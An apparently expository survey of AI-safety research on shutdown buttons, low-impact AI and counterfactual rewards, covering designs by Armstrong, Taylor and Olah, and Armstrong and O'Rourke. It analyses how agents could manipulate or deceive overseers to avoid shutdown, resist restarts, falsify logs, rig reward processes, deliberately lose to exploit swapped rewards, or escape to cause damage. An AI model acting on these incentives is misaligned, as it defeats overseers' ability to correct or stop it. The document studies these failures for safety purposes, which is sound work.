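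Armstrong also described a version without any gas. A computer runs the AI to find the probability it assigns to each of the 2^100 possible strings, then sends the least probable one, or the first in order if several tie. Raising the probability of any string makes the computer less likely to send it, so the AI has to give them all the same probability. The designers, however, know that the computer will then send the first string, which is 100 zeros. Armstrong preferred the gas because he thought it easier to define a miracle at a point in space and time than to be sure that the AI could not evade the computational restrictions. The AI might also fail to assign exactly equal probabilities, and the designers would then no longer know which string the computer would send.

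### A world in which the AI never started

The same kind of wire appears in Armstrong's work on low-impact AI, which pursues its goal while otherwise changing the world very little. The AI needs a baseline to measure its impact against, and an obvious one is the world in which nobody ever switched it on. But simply conditioning on "the AI never started" would make the usual causes of project failure more likely, such as the money running out or an engineer finding a dangerous fault. The AI would then compare its own world with one that differed long before the launch.

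Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) uses a random event to define the baseline. One AI writes the source code for another and sends it through a stochastic process that very occasionally erases it, and the baseline is the world in which the code is erased. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein put the random event in the wire that switches the AI on. The signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and "the AI was never on" means that the gas blocked the signal. The money, the staff and the AI's design are the same whether or not the signal gets through.

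The AI knows that it is on and does not act as if the gas had blocked the signal. It compares what it expects given that it is on with what it would expect given a block. Neither expectation depends on how likely a block is, so the designers can make blocks as rare as they like, which lets them use the AI almost every time. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but mention that a counterfactual supposition might better isolate the AI's causal effects. If the block is independent of everything that comes before it, the two methods should largely agree.

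The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its ordinary goal, R measures its impact and μ sets how heavily the impact counts. The designers put an upper limit on u so that no success can make up for an enormous impact.

Defining R is harder than it looks, because the AI itself exists in one set of worlds and not in the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is infinite here for that reason. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest describing each world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the list of their values, the impact is the largest difference in the probability of any list:

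R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | blocked)|.

The variables have to leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption.

Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (2013) measures the evidence that the AI leaves behind. It imagines a far more powerful reasoner that examines the whole region around the Earth and beyond, 50 years later, and tries to work out whether the AI ever existed. Let S be everything there is to see at that time, slightly blurred. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

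P(S | on) / P(S | blocked).

A ratio near 1 means S is almost no evidence about whether the AI existed. The AI cannot know S in advance, so it estimates the average ratio and tries to keep it low.

Suppose the only possible trace is an abandoned factory. The reasoner would find one with probability 0.5 if the AI had been on, and 0.1 if the gas had blocked the signal. Finding a factory gives a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and finding none gives 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The average ratio over the futures the AI expects is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.56 ≈ 2.8. If the AI never builds a factory and leaves the probability at 0.1, the average is 1, the lowest possible value.

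Armstrong and Levinstein adapted this measure for a reasoner so powerful that it would always detect the AI eventually. They give it randomly chosen data from the future and ask what proportion it needs before the expected ratio, in either direction, exceeds 10. A tiny sample would be enough to reveal an AI that had rebuilt the planet. Their formula uses this proportion as the penalty R, which appears to be backwards, because a larger proportion means a smaller impact and should therefore give a smaller penalty.

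All these measures depend on what people would do after a block. If they saw that the AI had failed to start, they would probably switch it on again. The baseline would then contain the same AI running a few minutes late, and taking over the world would count as low impact because the late AI would have done the same. People might also conclude from such an improbable failure that all their models were wrong, and behave strangely.

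Armstrong's *Humans get different counterfactuals* proposes a second, much more common block to hide the rare one. The first stage stops the signal 1% of the time. If the signal gets through, the next stage stops it with a tiny probability ε. People cannot tell which stage stopped it, but if ε is one in a billion, they will be right about 99.99999% of the time when they blame the common block. They can also plan for a 1% failure and commit in advance not to try again. The AI uses the rare block as its baseline, but people in that world react as they would to the common one. This scheme already loses one run in a hundred, so it isn't obvious why the common block could not serve as the baseline by itself, if it is equally random.

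Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that even the smallest physical difference between the two worlds would spread. In his example, an AI answers a question with "YES", and seeing the answer makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

One commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's probabilities, which a sneeze would hardly change. A hurricane depends on so many chance events that a sneeze that causes one in some worlds would prevent one in others. This seems right for chaotic effects, but another commenter described an effect that the AI could predict, in which its answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would reveal how important the answer was, so the AI might do something drastic to keep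 history close to the baseline. The first commenter wanted to avoid this by penalising only effects within the next hour and letting people read the answer after that, so that the answer itself would incur no penalty.

### Finding the fluke in the AI's model of the world

In both designs, the AI's goal has to refer to the right physical event. Designers might find it easiest to specify a record of the event, such as an entry in the log of a detector attached to the wire. They could give the AI utility u if the log contains an entry for the gas rewriting the signal, and C otherwise.

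Suppose that the gas does this with probability 2^-100, and that somebody falsifies the log with probability 10^-9. These numbers are only an illustration. If the log reports a fluke, the probability that one really occurred is

2^-100 / (2^-100 + 10^-9) ≈ 8 × 10^-22.

The AI therefore acts as if somebody had falsified the log. In almost all the worlds it cares about, the signal has got through and the second AI will start, so the intended false belief disappears. It also acts as if there were an intruder in the laboratory, and its effective world model includes whatever else is typical of days with intruders. If the AI can falsify the log itself, it may have a strong incentive to do so. Using a more common chance event would reduce these problems. If the event had a probability of one in a million and the risk of tampering were the same, 99.9% of the reports would be genuine.

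Tying utility to the fluke itself removes this problem, because a falsified log then yields only C. But the designers have to pick out a particular region of gas at a particular moment in the AI's own description of the world. *The mathematics of reduced impact* acknowledges that the AI needs a good ontology (a set of concepts for describing the world) and has to locate the event in that world. Armstrong thought these problems were much simpler than those of other approaches to counterfactuals. The commenter who had answered Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could define even a future random event for an AI.

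A reader of *Reduced impact AI* worried that the AI might misidentify itself as well as the event. The AI might see its own message on the output wire, conclude that the gas had produced the message, and decide that it must be some other AI to which the restrictions didn't apply. Armstrong replied that he had banned the AI from reasoning from its own existence in this way, but he agreed that the symbols in the formula have to refer to the right things, "or else the whole method fails".

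Even when the AI has identified the fluke correctly, it may find an odd explanation for what happens next. Suppose the gas has wiped out the signal and ON arrives anyway. The random digits match the code with probability 2^-100. If there is also a one-in-a-billion chance that an engineer noticed the fault and sent ON again, the AI will act as if that engineer exists. It will correctly believe that the second AI is running, but its plans may involve an engineer who almost certainly doesn't exist.

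One of Armstrong's readers raised a similar objection to an AI that answers questions as if nobody would read the answers. The reader argued that once the AI saw that people had read an answer, it would act as if they had some mysterious way of recovering erased messages. Armstrong agreed, but noted that the AI would behave as intended until then, and its designers could switch it off first. They can't do that with an AI that is supposed to keep working after ON arrives.

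The researcher Daniel Dewey found the same difficulty in the low-impact design. *Reduced impact AI* describes an AI that has to supply coordinates for a giant laser to stop a comet heading for the Earth. Saving the planet has a large impact, so the penalty excludes the effects of the AI's message. To exclude them, the AI compares worlds in which it sent the message with worlds in which the gas blocked its start signal but the same message appeared. Armstrong proposed connecting the output wire to more noisy gas when the start signal is blocked, so that the right message would occasionally appear by chance. Dewey pointed out that a coherent message would instead suggest that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on, so the baseline would again contain a running AI.

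Armstrong therefore changed the condition to say that the gas, and no other process, had produced the message. The same change would rule out the imaginary engineer, because X would require the gas to have written the digits that reach the second AI. But another reader thought the AI would still look for a reason the gas had written what it did. The probability that random noise produces a given 100-byte message is about 10^-241, and almost any other explanation is more likely, including aliens who control the gas or a simulation that the AI mistakes for the real world. An AI that believed it was in a small simulation might not care about damaging anything outside its immediate surroundings. The reader suggested asking for one bit at a time, so that chance would remain a plausible explanation.

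Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest making the comparison less extreme by having something ordinary produce the output if the AI stays off. For example, the AI could recommend one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector could choose one if the gas blocks the AI's signal. The designers later announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The AI compares only worlds in which they announce that it did. A random choice leads to that announcement one time in a thousand, so explaining it doesn't require anything as exotic as aliens.

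Armstrong's *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events* describes an agent that can never believe that somebody assassinated President Kennedy. At first it thinks that the films are fake and the witnesses are deluded. As it investigates, the supposed conspiracy has to be more and more perfect, until the agent finds a miracle more likely, in which Lee Harvey Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes. By then its false belief affects its view of the past, but it expects much the same future as anyone else.

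The designer of a wire wants to give the AI a false belief that changes what it expects to happen afterwards but not what it believes about the past. Armstrong uses noisy wires and quantum events because real randomness lets the same past lead to different futures. If the AI can work out what causes the apparent noise, it will conclude that a different signal at the end of the wire requires a different past.

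In their most ambitious example, Armstrong and Levinstein use two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each has its own start signal and cares only about worlds in which the other's signal failed. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. In the worlds Alice cares about, Bob never turned on, so the laser misses and her coordinate has little impact. The same is true for Bob. Together the coordinates save the Earth, though neither AI would have been willing to have that much impact alone. But if Alice and Bob are robots that can meet, each has to explain how the other can be active after its signal failed. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations and behave unpredictably, so the scheme works only if neither can find out that the other is on.

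## The shutdown button forced by a die

In Armstrong's designs, the random event interrupts a signal. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described a version in which the event acts on the shutdown button itself and can hold it up or push it down. The idea grew out of a goal that Taylor had formalised with Chris Olah, another AI researcher. An agent with this goal pursues some quantity but ignores any effect it has on that quantity through one particular variable.

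### Ignoring one channel

Taylor and Olah's first example in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* is an agent whose goal is a high reward signal, C. A program, B, computes the reward, so an ordinary maximiser might rewrite B. Taylor and Olah wanted the agent to raise C by any means except changing B.

Their formula uses the agent's action twice. Let d and d′ be two probability distributions over actions:

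```
v(d, d′) = E[U(C)]   with  A drawn from d,    B drawn from P(B | do(A))
                     and   A′ drawn from d′,  C drawn from P(C | do(A′), do(B))
```

The first action, A, determines B, and the second, A′, determines everything else while B stays as A set it. The agent may adopt a distribution d only if no d′ makes v(d, d′) higher than v(d, d). So d must be the best choice when the agent treats B as fixed, with the probabilities that d gives it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such d exists, as long as the agent can choose at random.

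Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with a game of four actions:

| Action | What happens to the button | U if pressed | U if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nobody presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | The overseers press it | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 0 | 9 |

If the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at p, simply shutting down is worth 10p, compared with 5p for pressing the button first, and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − p), compared with 9(1 − p) for destroying the button. So the agent never tampers with the button, but it can't settle on either shutting down or making paperclips. If it is sure to shut down, nobody will press the button, and with p = 0 it would do better to make paperclips. If it is sure to make paperclips, the overseers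 will press the button, and with p = 1 it would do better to shut down. The only stable choice is to toss a fair coin between the two.

Under the formula, this coin toss is worth 5, but the agent's real utility is always 0. If the agent shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips, and if it makes paperclips, the overseers press the button and the paperclips don't count. The game is a little unfair, because every action that leaves the button alone has a real utility of 0.

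The same post describes a longer game in which the agent could do better. On each of ten steps, it can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it. The overseers press the button after the eighth paperclip. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody ever presses the button, and the number of steps spent shut down if somebody does. An agent that made seven paperclips and then shut down would get 7. By one commenter's calculation, the rule instead makes the agent shut down at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise make paperclips until the overseers press the button. It gets 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, for an average of about 1.1.

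Armstrong proposed a simpler variant in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. An ordinary maximiser with background evidence e weights each value of B by its probability given the action a. Armstrong's agent drops the action from that probability:

```
ordinary maximiser:   Σb P(b | a, e) · E[u | b, a, e]
Armstrong's variant:  Σb P(b | e)    · E[u | b, a, e]
```

To calculate P(b | e), the designers have to assume what the agent will do, such as take a default action or choose uniformly at random. The agent then doesn't need to find a stable distribution, but the assumption may have little to do with its real behaviour. One commenter imagined a default of random actions, which would never lead anyone to press the button. The agent would be confident that nobody was going to press it, and wouldn't check.

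The variant conditions on the state of the button, so it also allows the lottery trick, in which an agent arranges for the button to be pressed if its ticket loses. Another commenter noticed this three years later. Taylor and Olah's formula avoids the trick by using do(B). With ordinary conditioning, their rule might not settle on a single plan. Arbital's survey describes an agent that expects an asteroid to hit the Earth with probability 0.99 and assumes the button will be pressed with probability 0.1. The agent plans to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits, which in effect cuts the chance of a hit to 0.1. But this plan makes the real probability of a press 0.99, so the agent then does better to press if and only if the asteroid misses. That lowers the probability of a press to 0.01, and the first plan looks better again.

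In *Games for factoring out variables*, Armstrong describes both rules as games between two players, one whose action determines B and one whose action determines everything else. Under Taylor and Olah's rule, both players use the same strategy and neither can gain by changing it alone. Under Armstrong's rule, the designers fix the first player's strategy in advance. In reality there is only one agent, so the two actions always match. Suppose the players get W + 1 if one takes action l and the other takes r, and −W if both take l or both take r. A third action, c, yields −1 if both take it and 0 if only one does. Both rules choose only l and r, so the agent gets −W, however large W is, when choosing c would have given it −1. A commenter objected that tossing a coin between l and r gives each player an average of ½. Armstrong replied that the second player was only part of the model.

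*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later treated Taylor's rule as a special case of a broader method, in which an agent counts only some of the causal paths from its actions to its utility.

### A coin that the agent ignores

A commenter on Taylor and Olah's post described an agent that makes either a staple or a paperclip after seeing a fair coin land. Somebody then presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. The agent receives α for a paperclip if the button goes down, β for a staple if it stays up, and nothing otherwise. It ought to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which would earn it 2.5 on average if α is 3 and β is 2.

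An agent that follows the channel-ignoring rule gives the button a probability of ½ of going down whatever the coin shows, because do(B) removes the link between them:

v = ½ · (3 · P(paperclip) + 2 · P(staple))

Under this formula, always making paperclips is worth 1.5 and following the coin is worth 1.25. The agent therefore always makes paperclips and actually earns 1.5, one unit less than it could have earned.

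The commenter regretted this result, but someone replied that the designers seemed to want it, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and they had told the agent to ignore effects through the button. The commenter answered that the agent in the example fails a further requirement, which is to notice signs of a coming press, such as a hand moving towards the button, without trying to change whether the press happens. The commenter imagined an agent that would see people preparing to shut it down, conclude that its goal was probably wrong, and begin a safe shutdown before it did more damage.

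Taylor apparently knew of a rule with this property, but it wasn't reflectively consistent, meaning an agent following it would want to rewrite itself. The comments on Armstrong's variant explain how this can happen. Suppose the agent revises P(b) as evidence comes in. At an early step it still models the button as independent of that evidence, so it expects its later revisions to be mistakes and may replace itself with an agent that keeps P(b) fixed.

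### How the die works

Taylor's construction replaces do(B) with a physical event. The overseers can press the button only at a certain time t. There are two utility functions, Ua for an unpressed button and Ub for a pressed one. For example, Ua might reward making paperclips and Ub might reward a safe shutdown. A three-sided die, X, decides who controls the button:

| Result | Probability | Effect |
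|---|---|---|
| a | ε | A hidden mechanism holds the button up |
| b | ε | A hidden mechanism pushes the button down |
| ∅ | 1 − 2ε | The button works normally |

The agent can see whether the button has gone down, but it cannot see the die. Its utility function is

U = q[X=a]Ua + (1 − q)[X=b]Ub,

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. If the die meets the conditions of independence and no side effects, then

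E[U] = ε · (q · E[Ua | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) · E[Ub | do(pressed)]).

As in the earlier designs, the size of ε doesn't affect the agent's choices. The constant q affects them because 1 − q replaces the probability of a press. If q is almost 1, the agent plans as though nobody will press the button, as it would under utility indifference. If 1 − q equals the real probability of a press given the agent's behaviour, the agent follows Taylor and Olah's rule. Taylor set q to ½ for the discussion.

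If the button is still up after time t, the agent can rule out b, so Ua is the only part of its utility it can still affect. If the button is down, it can rule out a, and only Ub matters. In both cases the die has almost certainly landed on ∅ and the agent's utility is 0 whatever it does, but it can't be sure. It therefore shuts down after a genuine press, just as an AI with Armstrong's noisy wire keeps working after the ON code arrives.

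Before time t, the agent maximises the average of Ua and Ub. It gathers resources useful for either, and puts off important decisions until it has seen the button. Suppose that committing everything to paperclips at once yields 10 under Ua and 0 under Ub, and that waiting yields 8 under either. With q = ½, committing yields 5 on average and waiting yields 8, so the agent waits. In the running example, the overseers really press the button with probability 0.135, so committing at once would yield 8.65 on average. If the designers set q to 0.865, the agent commits at once.

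The agent has no reason to touch the button before time t. If the die lands on a, pushing the button achieves nothing. If it lands on b, the button will go down however well the agent guards it. If it lands on ∅, the agent's utility is 0 anyway. The agent cannot affect the die either. In a discussion under his later post *The best value indifference method so far*, Armstrong at first claimed that an agent could influence this kind of event, but a commenter persuaded him that it could not.

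Utility indifference gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and the die also fixes this fault. In the construction machinery example, suppose making the machines stop on command lowers Ua by 0.1 and leaving that feature out lowers Ub by 50. With q = ½, the feature loses the agent 0.05 utility and saves it 25, so the agent includes it. Carey and Everitt, who call the version with an exact do-operator "causal indifference", make the same point about preparing for shutdown.

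Taylor assumes that the agent cannot see the die, but the agent would benefit from looking. If it knew before time t that the die had landed on a, it could commit to paperclips and get 10 instead of 8. If it knew the result was b, it could prepare for the shutdown, perhaps with a similar gain. It would lose nothing by finding ∅, because its utility in that case is 0 anyway. But it would almost always find ∅, and it would then have no reason to obey the button. The designers can avoid this by rolling the die at time t, so that there is nothing to see beforehand. Afterwards the agent can tell from the button which utility function to pursue, and seeing the die wouldn't help it.

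### Bets about what the overseers saw

Taylor thought that the design had some desirable properties but ultimately failed, for two reasons. The first is that the agent makes bad bets about people's intentions. In the running example, if ε is one in a million, the probabilities after the button goes down are:

| | Actual | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism pushed the button | 0.0000074 | 1 |
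| Somebody tried to press the button | almost 1 | 0.135 |
| The overseers saw misbehaviour | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays 1 unit if the overseers saw nothing and loses 3 units if they saw something. The agent values the bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and accepts. Under the actual probabilities, it loses about 1.7 units on average.

If the button stays up, the agent makes the opposite mistake. The chance that the overseers saw anything is then about 0.012, but the agent still acts as if it were 0.1. It would pay 0.5 units for insurance that pays 10 units if they saw something, and would lose about 0.38 units on average.

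An agent that only wanted to shut down would not value winnings, so the first bet requires a Ub that does. But a shutdown agent can make the same mistake when it decides how to shut down. Suppose that an emergency stop loses 1 unit of utility, while a routine stop loses nothing unless the overseers have seen a real fault, in which case it loses 3. The agent expects a routine stop to lose 0.3 and chooses it, but the real average loss is 2. So when overseers press the button because something has gone badly wrong, the agent makes a routine stop instead of an emergency stop.

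The agent's mistake lasts only until it learns what people did. The die is independent of their actions, so in the worlds where it lands on b, the overseers still try to press the button as often as usual. If the agent sees somebody press it, or hears why they did, it can draw the normal conclusions. Someone who wants to exploit the agent has to bet with it before then, perhaps by signing a contract before time t that applies only if the button goes down.

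An agent with Fallenstein's randomly failing wire avoids these particular bets. When a command gets through, the agent pursues its shutdown goal with its ordinary beliefs, and correctly assigns a probability of 0.67 to the overseers having seen something.

### Preparing for people who use other means

The second failure occurs when the die has landed on a and people try to press the button. They find that it won't go down, so they try to stop the agent in some other way, such as with bombs, which is Taylor's example. Such attempts lower Ua, so the agent has an incentive to prevent them, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically.

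Suppose that Ua is 10 if nobody interferes and 0 if people destroy the agent, and that people who find the button stuck always destroy the agent. If the die lands on a, somebody tries to press the button with probability 0.135. The agent would therefore give up to 1.35 units of Ua to stop people from reacting, exactly as much as an ordinary maximiser would have given up to block the button. Hiding all misbehaviour would cut the probability of an attempted press to 0.05 and be worth 0.85 units, also the same as before. With the die, the agent no longer has a reason to interfere with the button, but it has an equally strong reason to deceive the people who might press it.

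When ε is one in a million, somebody finds the button held up by the die about once in 7.4 million runs. The agent prepares for this as though it happened in 13.5% of the runs where the button stays up. Its preparations would also work against people in the ordinary world. The button stops working after time t, so bombs or a power switch may be the only ways left to control the agent, and it has spent its effort on defeating them.

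The reverse can also happen. If the die lands on b, the button goes down, and there is a 0.865 probability that nobody wanted it to. People may then try to restart the agent. If Ub rewards staying off, the agent has a reason to make restarting difficult, which would also make it harder for overseers who pressed the button by mistake to undo it.

Armstrong accepted both of Taylor's objections. In *All the indifference designs*, he wrote that his 2010 proposal was vulnerable to the second. A designer wants to compare a world where people press the button with one where they choose not to. But the random event produces a world where they tried to press it and failed, and they may behave very differently there.

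The researcher Paul Christiano had raised much the same concerns a year before Taylor, in a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), which recommended building counterfactuals from chance events that an AI cannot manipulate. Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs. He thought it was a more serious problem that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on what people do in extremely improbable situations. If a button that almost never fails did fail, people would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway.

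Taylor considered having the overseers promise not to use other means when the button fails, but found this "both brittle and unrealistic". If people would break the promise one time in ten, the agent would still give up 0.135 units to manipulate them. If it loses only 0.01 units by manipulating them, they would have to keep the promise more than 99.2% of the time to remove the incentive. Two-thirds of the people who find the button stuck have just seen the agent misbehave, and they would have to let it carry on. They would also have had no practice, since almost nobody meets this situation. Armstrong's idea of hiding a rare block behind a common one would give them some practice, but the shutdown button would then have to fail fairly often.

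Ordinary faults are a further difficulty. Suppose the button sticks for mechanical reasons one time in a thousand. For every press that the die blocks, about a thousand fail because of a fault, and the overseers cannot tell the two apart. If they promise to respect the presses that the die blocks, they would also have to leave a misbehaving agent running after an ordinary mechanical failure. The designers could add a light that shows when the die has intervened, but the agent might see it too. If it saw the light off, it would know the die had landed on ∅ and would have no reason to obey the button.

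### Replacing the die with an exact intervention

Taylor attributed both failures to the agent ignoring almost all the real probability, which lies in the worlds where the die lands on ∅. The first bet would still be a bad one if the interventions were less rare, with each mechanism intervening in 1% of runs. The true probability that the overseers saw misbehaviour, given a press, would still be about 0.63, while the effective probability is 0.1 whatever ε is.

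An agent that planned with an exact do(B) would accept the same bet. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes such an agent, whose designer arrived at the idea independently. The agent uses no random device. It deletes every arrow into the button in its causal model and gives the button a 50% chance of being down. It would ignore a hand moving towards the button and shut down only when the button moved. It would not try to press or protect the button, and might step on it if somebody left it on the floor. The author later added a note calling the design obsolete because it makes incorrect side bets on whether somebody will press the button.

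Some of those side bets arise because the agent uses 50% as the probability that the button is pressed. Suppose a bet pays 1 unit if the button goes down and costs half a unit if it doesn't. The agent values it at 0.25, but with a real press probability of 0.135 it loses about 0.3 on average. Using the real probability would correct this mistake, as it would for q in Taylor's design. It would not correct bets on why the button went down, because the agent has deleted the connection between the button and its causes.

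The incentive to prevent resistance remains even under an exact intervention on the physical button. With probability 0.135, the overseers still decide to press it, find that it won't move and try something else. A formal intervention could instead act on their decision. If they have decided not to press, nobody discovers that the button is stuck, so that particular reason for resistance disappears. A mechanism inside the button cannot imitate this, because the random event would have to change somebody's mind, which would be hard to do without side effects.

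Some problems come from the die. An agent that planned with do(B) would not bet everything it owns on the die landing on a or b, or be tempted to look at the die early. It also would not need to explain the button's movement, so Christiano's worry about strange beliefs would not apply in the same way.

Armstrong follows Taylor in calling a goal that relies on a rare event to force the button a causal counterfactual. He calls a goal that conditions on the button's state an evidential counterfactual. An agent with an evidential goal would make neither of the mistakes Taylor described. It would infer from a press that the overseers had probably seen something, and from an unpressed button that they were probably content and unlikely to attack it. But it would also use the lottery trick. An agent that includes the connection between the button and its causes in its plans can exploit that connection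 to make good news look likely, while one that leaves it out misjudges the overseers. Taylor thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that avoids causal counterfactuals, but didn't know whether one exists.

An exact intervention also doesn't stop an agent from manipulating people for other reasons. In an example by Carey and Everitt, a person wants the agent to shut down half the time, and asks for a shutdown whenever they want one unless the agent has manipulated them. Manipulation happens to increase the agent's reward for its main task, so the agent manipulates the person even though it gains nothing from the effect on their request. It then obeys whatever they say. The person sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, and on average ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down at once.

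## The robot whose reward depends on random human checks

Taylor's die breaks the connection between the button and what the overseers saw, whereas the rare event in a design described by Armstrong and O'Rourke strengthens such a connection. A human checks a few of a robot's decisions at random, and the robot acts as if a human checked all of them.

### Wristbands for everyone

The robot gives wristbands to people as they arrive and serves drinks later. Only adults should have wristbands. Half the attendees are adults, and the robot's first impression of a person's age is right two-thirds of the time. It can find out someone's age for certain, but doing so lowers its reward by 1.

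A human checks the ID of a randomly chosen 1% of attendees. If the robot has made the wrong decision, the human deducts 1 unit of reward and corrects the mistake by removing the wristband or supplying one. The robot then gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

The designers hoped that the robot would give wristbands to the people who look adult. Its expected reward per attendee is higher if it gives one to everybody:

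```
everybody:              99/100 · 1 + 1/100 · (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (−1))          = 99/100
those who look adult:   1/2 · [99/100 · 1 + 1/100 · (2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−1))]  = 149/300
```

The second line has no term for people who look like minors, because they contribute nothing on average. Most of them get neither a wristband nor a drink. If the human finds that one of them is an adult, the robot pays the fine and then earns it back by serving the drink.

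The target variable B is whether the attendee has a wristband. The robot should use B to decide whom to serve, but 99% of the time the robot also decides B. The designers could raise the fine, but it would have to exceed 297 for the robot to do better by refusing a wristband to someone who looks like a minor than by giving them one. To set the fine, the designers would have to know how much the robot gains from each drink and how often the human checks.

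### Events that an agent cannot rig

The robot would have no such incentive if it could not affect B. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event Y unriggable if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. For every history h of actions and observations, and for any two policies π and π′,

P(Y | h; π) = P(Y | h; π′).

These are the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that wrongly thinks it can influence an event has as much reason to try as one that can.

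Designers can safely give an agent one reward if an unriggable event happens and another if it doesn't, but the events they care about are usually riggable. For example, they want to be able to press a shutdown button in response to what the agent does, so the agent's conduct has to affect the probability of a press. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a process for learning a reward is almost certainly riggable if people can modify the process while the agent is running.

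They also show that an unriggable process can still be exploited. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the probability that the agent ends up with the reward for a white win is ½ whether or not it swaps. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and deliberately loses. A stronger property, which they call uninfluenceability, requires that the reward depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

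### Two rare events and a guarantee

Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual reward uses two unriggable events to stand in for a riggable one. The agent should pursue a reward R1 if B happens and R0 if it doesn't. The designers choose events Y1 and Y0 and give the agent

P(Y1 | h) · R1(h) + P(Y0 | h) · R0(h)

for the complete history h. These conditions have to hold:

- Y0 and Y1 are both unriggable.
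- After every history, no policy can make B less likely than Y1, or make "not B" less likely than Y0. This is true if Y1 forces B to happen and Y0 prevents it.
- Once B is settled, the event that is still possible has a positive probability and is independent of the reward attached to it.

In an earlier version of the paper, the third condition instead required the probabilities of Y0 and Y1 to add up to the same constant after every history. The robot cannot meet that condition. The two probabilities add up to 1/100 at first, but to 1 after a fine, because a fine proves that a human has checked.

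The theorem says that if B is certain to happen whatever the agent does, the agent follows a policy that maximises R1. If B is certain not to happen, it maximises R0. The proof is short. When B is certain, the second condition gives Y0 a probability of zero, so

```
E[reward | h; π] = E[R1 if Y1 happens, otherwise 0 | h; π]
                 = P(Y1 | h) · E[R1 | h; π]                   independence
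```

The agent cannot change P(Y1 | h), so it ranks policies by the expected value of R1 alone. The theorem does not cover what the agent does while it can still influence B.

For the robot, let Y1 be the event that the human checks an adult, and Y0 the event that the human checks a minor. The paper numbers them the other way round. Each has a probability of 1/200. The robot earns 1 for serving a drink if Y1 happens and loses 1 if Y0 happens. Drinks served to anyone the human doesn't check don't count.

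Even if the robot gave nobody a wristband, the human would still put one on every adult they checked, so B is at least as likely as Y1. Likewise, "no wristband" is at least as likely as Y0. When the robot sees a wristband, it can rule out Y0, because the human would have removed a minor's wristband, so it serves the drink. When it sees no wristband, it can rule out Y1, so it refuses.

The robot also makes its first decision properly, although the paper's argument for this has a gap. The proof treats serving a drink as independent of Y1, which is true only after the robot has seen whether the person has a wristband. Before that, the two are correlated, because the robot serves people with wristbands and every adult whom the human checks has one. The result still holds because the wristband always matches the person's age after a check, so the robot serves exactly the adults. It therefore expects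 to earn 1/200 from drinks no matter who it gives wristbands to. Its first decision affects only the fines, which it keeps low by guessing ages as well as it can. Guessing loses it 1/300 on average, far less than the 1 it would lose by finding out a person's age.

### Acting as if a human always checks

The paper's theorem on effective disbelief gives almost the same result in another way. Suppose an agent receives a constant reward if an unriggable event Z happens, and its usual reward R otherwise. By the theorem, this agent behaves like a maximiser of R that believes Z is impossible. This is the same argument as the one about the constant C, extended to an agent that acts and observes many times.

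The paper gives the example of an agent that doesn't care what happens to it if a coin lands heads. The agent will bet on tails at any odds. If the coin has already landed and a fairly reliable witness is about to announce the result, the agent acts as if the witness will probably say "tails". If the witness says "heads", it acts as if the witness was mistaken.

For the robot, Z is the event that no human checks the attendee. The designers keep the original rewards for drinks, wristbands and fines, but count them only when a human has checked. The robot then acts as if a human always checks, so it expects a fine for every mistake and expects the human to correct every wristband. If it serves everyone who has a wristband by then, and nobody else, its expected rewards per attendee are:

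| The robot gives wristbands to | Original reward | Reward with Y0 and Y1 | As if a human always checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| everybody | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| those who look adult | 0.497 | 0.0017 | 0.167 |
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each value in the last column is a hundred times the one in the column before it, so both methods rank these policies in the same order. The second method is simpler for the designers because they only have to score the attendees a human has checked.

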